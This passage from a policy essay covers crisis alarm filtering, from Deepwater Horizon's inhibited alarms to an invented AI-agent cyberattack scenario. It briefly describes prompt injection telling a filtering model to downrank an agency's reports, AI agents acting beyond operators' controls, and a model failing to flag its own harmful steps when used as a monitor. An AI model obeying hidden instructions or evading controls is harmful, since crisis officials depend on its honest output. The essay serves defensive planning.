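Official investigators disagreed too. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) cited Williams's testimony that inhibiting a number of detectors was standard practice, and criticized Transocean for allowing it. A Transocean spokesman rejected key findings of the Coast Guard's report, according to HeraldNet's *Driller gets some blame in Gulf oil spill*. Investigators for the Republic of the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, confirmed in the *RMI DWH Investigation Report* that the system could sound the general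 alarm automatically and that the crew did not use this function. But they noted that the Coast Guard's own manual called for a person to sound it, and concluded that the setting did not contribute to the disaster. The Marshall Islands had an interest in that conclusion, since the Coast Guard had criticized its oversight of the rig.

The accounts differ less than they first appear to. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011), a critique from a maritime news site, also says that the bridge still saw alarms from inhibited detectors. The gas alarms reached the bridge that night, but under that setting everyone else would be warned only when somebody on the bridge decided to warn them.

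That person, Andrea Fleytas, an officer responsible for keeping the rig in position, was soon overloaded. She saw gas alarms from two areas. The drill floor phoned to report trouble controlling the well, and the engine control room phoned to ask what was happening. Fleytas testified that there were "hundreds" of gas alarms within seconds of the second call. AwesomeStories, a website that quotes the hearing, says she had learned to sound the general alarm when more than one light flashed. She sounded it after the first explosion. "It was a lot to take in," she told investigators. The Coast Guard found that she had not told the engine control room about the gas or advised it to shut down the engines, which nobody had trained her to do.

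WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams believed a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. That is plausible, but the surge of gas alarms began only moments before the blast, so people might have had very little time to react. The setting was meant to avoid waking people, yet none of the 11 who died was last seen in the sleeping quarters; they were on or near the drill floor, in the rooms that handled drilling mud, or at a crane. An earlier alarm might have helped some of them, but there is no good evidence that the setting cost lives. The case is stronger evidence that a person who decides which warnings to pass on can be overwhelmed by the same flood as everyone else.

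### How people behave behind a filter

Transocean had a point about false alarms. Williams, who had complained about the inhibited alarm, was on the phone with his wife earlier that evening when she heard an announcement in the background and asked whether he needed to go. He told her that it was only about gas levels. He later testified that such alarms were so frequent that he had become "somewhat immune to them".

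Experiments have produced the same response. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students did a task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were true. Someone who treated the 205 filtered reports this way would act on about five, and might not choose the right ones. A reader can judge a report by its content, but only after giving it some attention.

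The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, without checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when a gauge needed a response but missed a few events. Students without the aid caught 97% of those events, while students with it caught 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although it contradicted gauges they knew were reliable.

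The gauges were in plain view throughout. A filter hides the reports it discards, so an officer who relies on it has even less chance of noticing what it missed.

Experts who use modern AI systems make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly assigned half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the others, although both groups had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The AI agent's wrong verdicts misled analysts in the phishing trial in the same way.

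Distrust and automation bias can affect the same person. An officer who has opened 100 useless reports may start to skim the ones the filter passes, while still assuming that anything it discarded was worthless.

### What AI summaries leave out

A summary is also a filter, because it passes on some statements and discards the rest. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 1.47% of the sentences in the notes had no basis in the transcripts. The clinicians judged about one in six of the omissions serious.

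That is one serious omission for roughly every 170 sentences spoken, or about 0.6%. The miss rate among the sentences that mattered must have been higher, because much of any consultation is small talk or repetition. Comparing the 0.6% with the example filter's 1% miss rate therefore makes the notes look more reliable than they were.

Summaries can also overstate what a report says. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten AI models. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to draw broader conclusions than the original text supported. Newer models may well do better. In a crisis, a qualification left out of a summary can be the most important part of the report. People drop qualifications too, as officials did with the governor's remark about the levees during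 Katrina, but an AI system could repeat the mistake in every summary it writes.

### New kinds of event

Developers can train a filter on old reports that people have sorted, or give a language model a description of the reports to keep. Both methods require someone to know beforehand what a decisive report looks like, which is hardest to know in a new kind of event.

Testing doesn't settle whether a filter will keep the few reports that matter. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of decisive reports, a tester would need to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. If each crisis produces five, that takes 60 similar crises. Testers can invent reports to reach that number, but only about dangers they have thought of.

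The staff also might not notice a failure, because the number of reports they receive would barely change. If the filter passed only 40% of decisive reports in an unfamiliar event, instead of 99%, they would receive about 202 reports instead of 205.

A filter trained on past decisions can also learn to repeat their mistakes. About two hours before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew finished testing whether the well was sealed. Two connected pipes should have shown the same pressure, but one read 1,400 pounds per square inch and the other read zero. Some of the crew reportedly attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", and the crew judged the test a success. A filter trained on decisions like that would learn to discard such readings. A language model might do better if its training or prompt included the fact that the two pressures should match, since it could flag the contradiction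 without an example of a similar accident.

Setting the filter to pass anything unusual would add false alarms just when the staff have least time for them, because a disaster produces many unusual reports that don't matter.

### Senders who want to fool the filter

So far, the reports have come from people who want the center to understand them. An attacker who knows how a filter works can write messages that it will pass. If 1,000 of these get through in the example, the filter misses no more decisive reports than before, but they make up only 0.4% of the roughly 1,205 reports the staff receive. Someone who reads 50 at random will then see 0.2 decisive reports on average, down from 1.2 without the attack.

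An attacker can also try to get a true report discarded. If the filter merges duplicates, for example, the attacker could send dozens of near-copies of a real warning, each containing an obvious falsehood, so that the whole group looks like a hoax. An attacker can also hide instructions to the language model in a message, such as to rate every report from a certain agency as unimportant.

Keeping the filter's rules secret would make them harder to exploit, but honest senders need to know some of them. A hospital may leave out the location and time if it doesn't know the filter looks for them. It seems safer to publish what a good report should contain and to verify the sender by some means other than the text.

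### Safeguards and what they cost

The effect of adding an independent second filter as a precaution depends on how the center combines the two. The results below assume that both filters have the error rates in the example and that their errors really are independent.

| Rule | Reports to read | Chance of losing at least one decisive report |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 205 | 5% |
| Pass a report if either filter would | 401 | 0.05% |
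| Pass a report only if both would | 9 | 10% |

Passing a report if either filter would pass it is much safer, but gives the staff more than three extra hours of reading. If the second filter also misses half of what the first one misses, the risk falls only to about 2.5%, and the extra reading may take just as long. Adding more filters doesn't solve the problem. With 15 filters whose false alarms are independent, the staff would have about 2,600 reports to read, which would take more than 40 hours. A second filter is most useful if it works differently from the first. One might be a language model, and the other a simple rule that passes every report from a dam, a hospital or a power station.

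Checking a random sample of discarded reports is unlikely to rescue a particular one. The example filter discards about 9,795 reports, so an officer who spends 100 minutes reading 100 of them has about a 1% chance of finding a particular lost report. Sampling is better at exposing faults that affect many reports. If the filter discards everything in Spanish, and such reports make up 5% of the discarded pile, a sample of 100 is almost certain to include some. A center could do most of this checking on quiet days, when officers have more time.

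Links to sources, like the screenshots at the university's security center, help an officer catch a summary that overstates a report, though checking each link takes perhaps a minute. But a summary has no links to the reports it left out. A short list of what the filter discarded, with counts, would partly solve this problem. An officer who knows that dams matter would notice "14 messages about a spillway" within a minute or two.

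The best protection against a blind spot shared by all the models is a way for people to bypass the filter, such as a phone number for urgent news, because the sender then decides what is important. On Deepwater Horizon, someone on the drill floor called the bridge to say that the crew were having trouble controlling the well, which the bridge could not have learned from the gas alarms alone. But a call helps only if the caller or the person who answers understands what the news means. At Three Mile Island, someone phoned the control room about the water in the sump, and the crew still did not recognize the leak.

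The line could also fill up. If 1% of the people who sent the 9,995 ordinary reports called it, and each call took three minutes, answering them would take five hours. The center could give the number only to people it knows, such as dam operators and hospital managers. That would keep the line clear and make it harder for an attacker to use, but it would also shut out a stranger who was the first to see something new.

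The Marshall Islands investigators who studied the rig saw merit in a general alarm that sounds by itself after a delay if circumstances prevent the crew from acting. The Coast Guard's manual mentions an international rule that allows this when nobody acknowledges the first alarm within two minutes. An emergency operations center could similarly send an urgent report to a second person if the first doesn't respond. This would take almost no attention on an ordinary day. But an overloaded officer may acknowledge a report without acting on it, so the timer should stop only when somebody records a decision.

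The rig's alarm system also had a key-operated switch that silenced the alarms during tests and maintenance. A recurring alarm reminded the crew when the switch was on.

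## What decision-makers could absorb in a fast AI crisis

A filter is useful only if the people using it have time to examine what it lets through. They might have very little time in an AI crisis, an emergency that AI systems cause or drive and in which officials must decide within hours or days.

Attackers already use AI to move faster. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes intrusions in which AI agents carry out stages of the attack automatically. CISA has responded to numerous such incidents in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

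### An invented attack

In this invented scenario, five officials learn at noon that AI agents have broken into a company that lets hospitals and water utilities manage their computers remotely. The agents have already reached 40 of its customers and are spreading. The officials have until six o'clock to decide whether to disconnect the company's service, which would also cut hospitals off from some of their own records. They must also decide whether to ask the developer of the AI model behind the agents to shut it down for everyone, and what to tell the public.

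The developer, four government agencies and three outside evaluators (organizations that test AI models) all investigate and use AI systems to write up what they find. Together they send the officials 2,000 findings, an average of 250 per sender. By comparison, the AI scan described earlier produced 3,560 findings from one business program.

The officials spend half of the six hours on information and the other half deciding, making calls and giving orders, so each has 180 minutes for findings. Suppose a finding takes 20 minutes to examine, including opening the evidence and working out how it affects a decision. If all five officials need the same understanding of the attack, they can examine nine findings, which is one in 222, or three for each decision.

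The twenty-minute figure is a guess. Alarm guidance gives an operator about ten minutes to deal with an alarm that has a known response, while curl's developers need hours or days to assess a security report.

The officials could divide the findings among themselves and examine 45, but each would know about only nine. If they brief each other for two minutes on every finding, the total drops to 30, because each official examines six in two hours and spends the third hour giving or hearing briefings.

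| How the group works | Findings examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five examine each finding for 20 minutes | 9 | 1 in 222 |
| All five examine each finding for 5 minutes | 36 | 1 in 56 |
| They divide the findings, take 20 minutes each and brief each other | 30 | 1 in 67 |
| They divide the findings, take 5 minutes each and brief each other | 60 | 1 in 33 |
| AI acts on 1,800, and all five examine the rest for 20 minutes each | 9 | 1 in 22 of those left |

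When the officials divide the work, making checks four times as fast only doubles the total, because briefings then take up two-thirds of their time. If AI acts on 90% of the 2,000 findings, 200 still remain. To leave only nine, it would have to act on 1,991.

More staff would help, up to a point. About 220 analysts could check all 2,000 findings in three hours, and a large government may have that many. But they would still have to condense their results for the same five people.

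Under all these assumptions, officials see only a small part of what arrives, so the choice of findings matters more than the speed of reading. If five of the 2,000 findings would change a decision, nine chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. Nine well-chosen findings could be enough. On the day Katrina struck, for example, officials in Washington needed only one confirmed report of a levee breach.

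### Who would receive the alerts

Heads of government and company leaders promised to share warnings of this kind when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

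The signers call rapid alert systems essential, but the text does not name any recipients, set a deadline for sending alerts, or limit how many a signer may send. The signers recognize the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help, but they do not set one up. If each of the 18 signers on the Dutch list sent its own analysis of one attack to all the others, they would exchange 306 messages.

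The Paris Call supports a common classification for incidents, which would make them easier to sort. The French safety group CeSIA found the agreement too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum essay, points out that no international body coordinates responses to AI incidents, and the Paris Call does not create one.

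In the United States, CISA is the most obvious agency to receive reports from the hospitals and utilities. A new rule under a 2022 law (CIRCIA) would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Even under the rule, a hospital in the scenario could report 66 hours after the officials had to decide and still meet the deadline.

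*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a faster system, in which AI developers would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. A six-hour crisis would end well before the 24-hour limit, so the requirement to notify immediately matters more.

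Reporting rules have a different purpose from emergency plans, however. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body, distinguishes reporting an incident to an authority afterwards from containing it as it happens. The forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The Future Society, a nonprofit, makes the same complaint, noting that California, New York and the European Union require AI incident reports, but that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

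Governments have started to fill this gap. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The US AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), aims to add AI to existing incident-response practices. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). These channels could give the officials better information, but each may also add to the amount they have to read.

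Developers' commitments to report incidents looked thin in late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic. The company had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, but that notice would concern the model's capabilities rather than an attack in progress. Anthropic has since signed the Paris Call.

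The closest thing to a sorting system is CISA's form for reporting cyber incidents, which the agency revised in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions and help analysts set priorities (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). According to Mascellino, it now includes questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. If 40 hospitals and utilities reported the same method in the same terms, an analyst could link the reports without interpreting 40 different descriptions. The change is modest, but it addresses missing context as well as volume.

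No published plan appears to limit how much analysis may reach decision-makers in an AI crisis, or to name who would choose that analysis. Unpublished provisions may exist. Tucker (2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*) reports that many details of the US government's new process with AI companies remain confidential.

### Responses written in advance

The officials would need far fewer findings if someone had already decided what to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents ("super intelligence" is the agencies' term). Its recommendations include a policy that lays out intended responses to defined scenarios, infrastructure to enforce that policy automatically, severity scores, and regular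 drills.

If a plan required the remote-access service to disconnect once intruders controlled ten of its customers, the officials would need only one fact to make that decision, and a few phone calls could confirm it. Such a plan may work even if it was written for human attackers because, according to CISA's November alert, the attacking agents use familiar tactics against familiar weaknesses, only faster and against more organizations.

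But responders need to know when to activate a plan, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should set off an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk.

Even choosing the right plan could be hard. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls. The officials in the scenario face a cyberattack if a criminal directed the agents, or a control incident that may also be a cyberattack if the agents acted on their own. They might not know which by six o'clock, so they could be unable to get past the first step of a plan that starts with that question.

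The officials could instead base their response on symptoms, as nuclear plants' emergency instructions have done since Three Mile Island. If unknown agents hold administrator accounts at several hospitals, officials have good reason to cut off the agents' access, whoever sent them.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, likewise advises that in the first six hours responders preserve evidence before interpreting it. This advice suits the decision to disconnect, if somebody saves the logs. It is less useful for the decision about the model, because shutting down the developer's service would achieve little if the attackers were running their own copy. Advance planning therefore helps most with containment, and the officials would still need to spend much of their reading time on the cause.

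### A limit that all senders share

If the developer alone cut its findings from 250 to 25, the officials would still receive 1,775. They could examine every finding, and have time for one urgent addition, if all eight senders agreed to send just one each.

The objection to an equal limit for everyone is that some senders are much harder to replace than others. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. If a developer leaves out a finding, there may be no other source for it, whereas four agencies may well describe the same network traffic. Outside evaluators might also suspect that officials were using a limit to keep out criticism.

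Limiting officials' reading time, for example to 20 minutes per sender, would be better than limiting senders to one finding, because they could make that finding 50 pages long. Senders would put everything else in a database that staff can search.

Someone needs the authority to set such a limit, but the senders in the scenario do not all answer to the same person. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the federal government's AI standards center lead the other agencies on AI risks. A lead agency could set a limit for the four agencies and ask the developer and evaluators to follow it. Under current cyber rules, by contrast, a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

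Australia has a mechanism for quickly convening critical infrastructure operators in a crisis, which could replace many written reports with one conversation. But an article in The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, argues that its legal framework does not adequately cover the AI supply chain. Whoever knows most about the AI model involved might therefore be left out of that conversation.

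### When the analysis may share the fault

Suppose that six of the eight senders used the same AI model that drives the attack to write their findings. If the model fails to classify some of its own harmful steps as harmful, it may also fail to flag them in a log. Six analyses concluding that the agents have stopped spreading would then be little better evidence than one, and about 1,500 of the 2,000 findings would be in doubt.

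Attackers might also corrupt the analysis directly. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the guidance describes how a compromised agent with few permissions can affect a more powerful one that uses its output. In the scenario, an agent that collects hospital logs could mislead the agent that writes the officials' summary.

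People could not read the logs from 40 organizations in six hours without AI. The developer's staff know the suspect model better than anyone, so banning their tools could remove the best source of information about it. A different company's model would be a safer check, although models from different companies share many errors. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations to validate the systems that monitor their AI agents. A developer could do this before any crisis by planting known misbehavior in a log and counting how much the monitor catches.

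Distrusting every finding can also do harm. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who cannot see why an AI system acted as it did may fail to establish how far an incident extends and then suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Officials who discarded 1,500 findings at once could make the same mistake. If each finding named the model that produced it, officials could discount those that agreed only because they came from the same model. They could also seek evidence that did not depend on any model, for example by calling a hospital's own engineers.

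### Approval for each action

Suppose the AI systems propose 400 actions, such as blocking an internet address or locking an account. Spending two minutes on each would take the officials more than 13 hours, so they would probably approve most of them without a proper check. This would give the appearance of human control without much of the benefit.

A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* expects that if attackers use AI agents, defenders will need the same tools to respond as quickly. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cybersecurity center, and its partners are more cautious in their May guidance. They advise organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than AI agents.

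The two positions are easier to reconcile if officials approve types of action instead of individual ones. CISA recommends that organizations authorize specific people to carry out containment actions that managers have approved and tested beforehand. An engineer at each hospital could then lock accounts without waiting for the five officials. An AI system could do the same where a mistake would be easy to reverse. Locking one account by mistake might delay a nurse for ten minutes, but disconnecting the remote-access service could affect patients at dozens of hospitals, so people should still make that decision.

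The developers that signed the Paris Call also committed to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control". The text does not name who could order a shutdown, and the commitment would not cover a copy that attackers ran elsewhere. If the officials spent an hour finding out who at the company could shut down the model, they would lose a sixth of their time.

### Alarm rules for AI analysis

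The AI equivalent of requiring a response for every alarm would be to reject any finding that does not begin with the decision it affects and the action it supports. Because the officials in the scenario face only three decisions, this rule would probably remove most of the 2,000 findings. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, similarly calls for each cyber reporting requirement to be tied to a public policy purpose.

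A rule that admits only alerts with a known response would also exclude some that officials need. Engineers can spend months working out how operators should respond to a low-pressure alarm, but an analyst in a new kind of crisis may notice something strange without knowing what anyone should do about it. The unexpected neutron readings at Three Mile Island were a clue of this kind. The rule should therefore also admit findings that contradict something the officials believe.

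The 2025 proposal for an incident regime applies a similar test by defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in an AI system's national security case, the argument that the system does not threaten national security. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* presents this definition as a way to avoid both missed threats and unnecessary alarms. The officials could list the beliefs behind their decisions, such as "the attackers cannot reach the hospitals' backups", and ask senders to name the belief that each finding undermines. They would then see why a warning about the backups mattered.

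A cap on messages carries over less well to an AI crisis. Like the alarm limit, it has to apply to what each reader receives, because eight senders who each sent a full allowance would send eight times too much. At 20 minutes per finding, one reader can take three an hour. But plants meet their alarm limits partly by removing unnecessary alarms long before an emergency, and nobody can review AI findings before they are produced. A cap imposed during the crisis would leave most findings unread, with all the risks of a strict filter.

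Priority labels would not solve this. If senders followed the alarm target and marked only 5% of their findings as high priority, the officials would receive 100 high-priority findings, 11 times what they could examine. Eight senders would probably also apply the label by different standards. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend severity scoring but list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until senders share a scale, it might work better for each to rank its findings and send only the top one.

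Two of the more technical alarm rules seem easier to adapt. An AI system that updates a forecast every few minutes needs something like an alarm's deadband, so that it does not interrupt the officials when the estimated chance of the attack reaching a power company goes from 61% to 63%. As an equivalent of suppression by plant state, the AI systems can hold back further arguments for disconnecting the service once the officials have done so, and pass on only evidence that the decision was wrong or has not worked.

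Alarm rules offer little guidance on asking questions. Operators cannot question an alarm panel, but an official can ask an AI system for the best evidence that the backups are safe. Examining the answer could be a much better use of 20 minutes than reading the next finding in the queue. However, those minutes come from the same budget, so officials who ask nine such questions will have no time left for a warning about something they did not think to ask about.

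Governments have no long record of AI crises to replay the way plants replay old alarms, but they could record the messages from a drill and replay them under different limits. The most useful measurement would be how many findings reached each official in the busiest 20 minutes, rather than the average over six hours.
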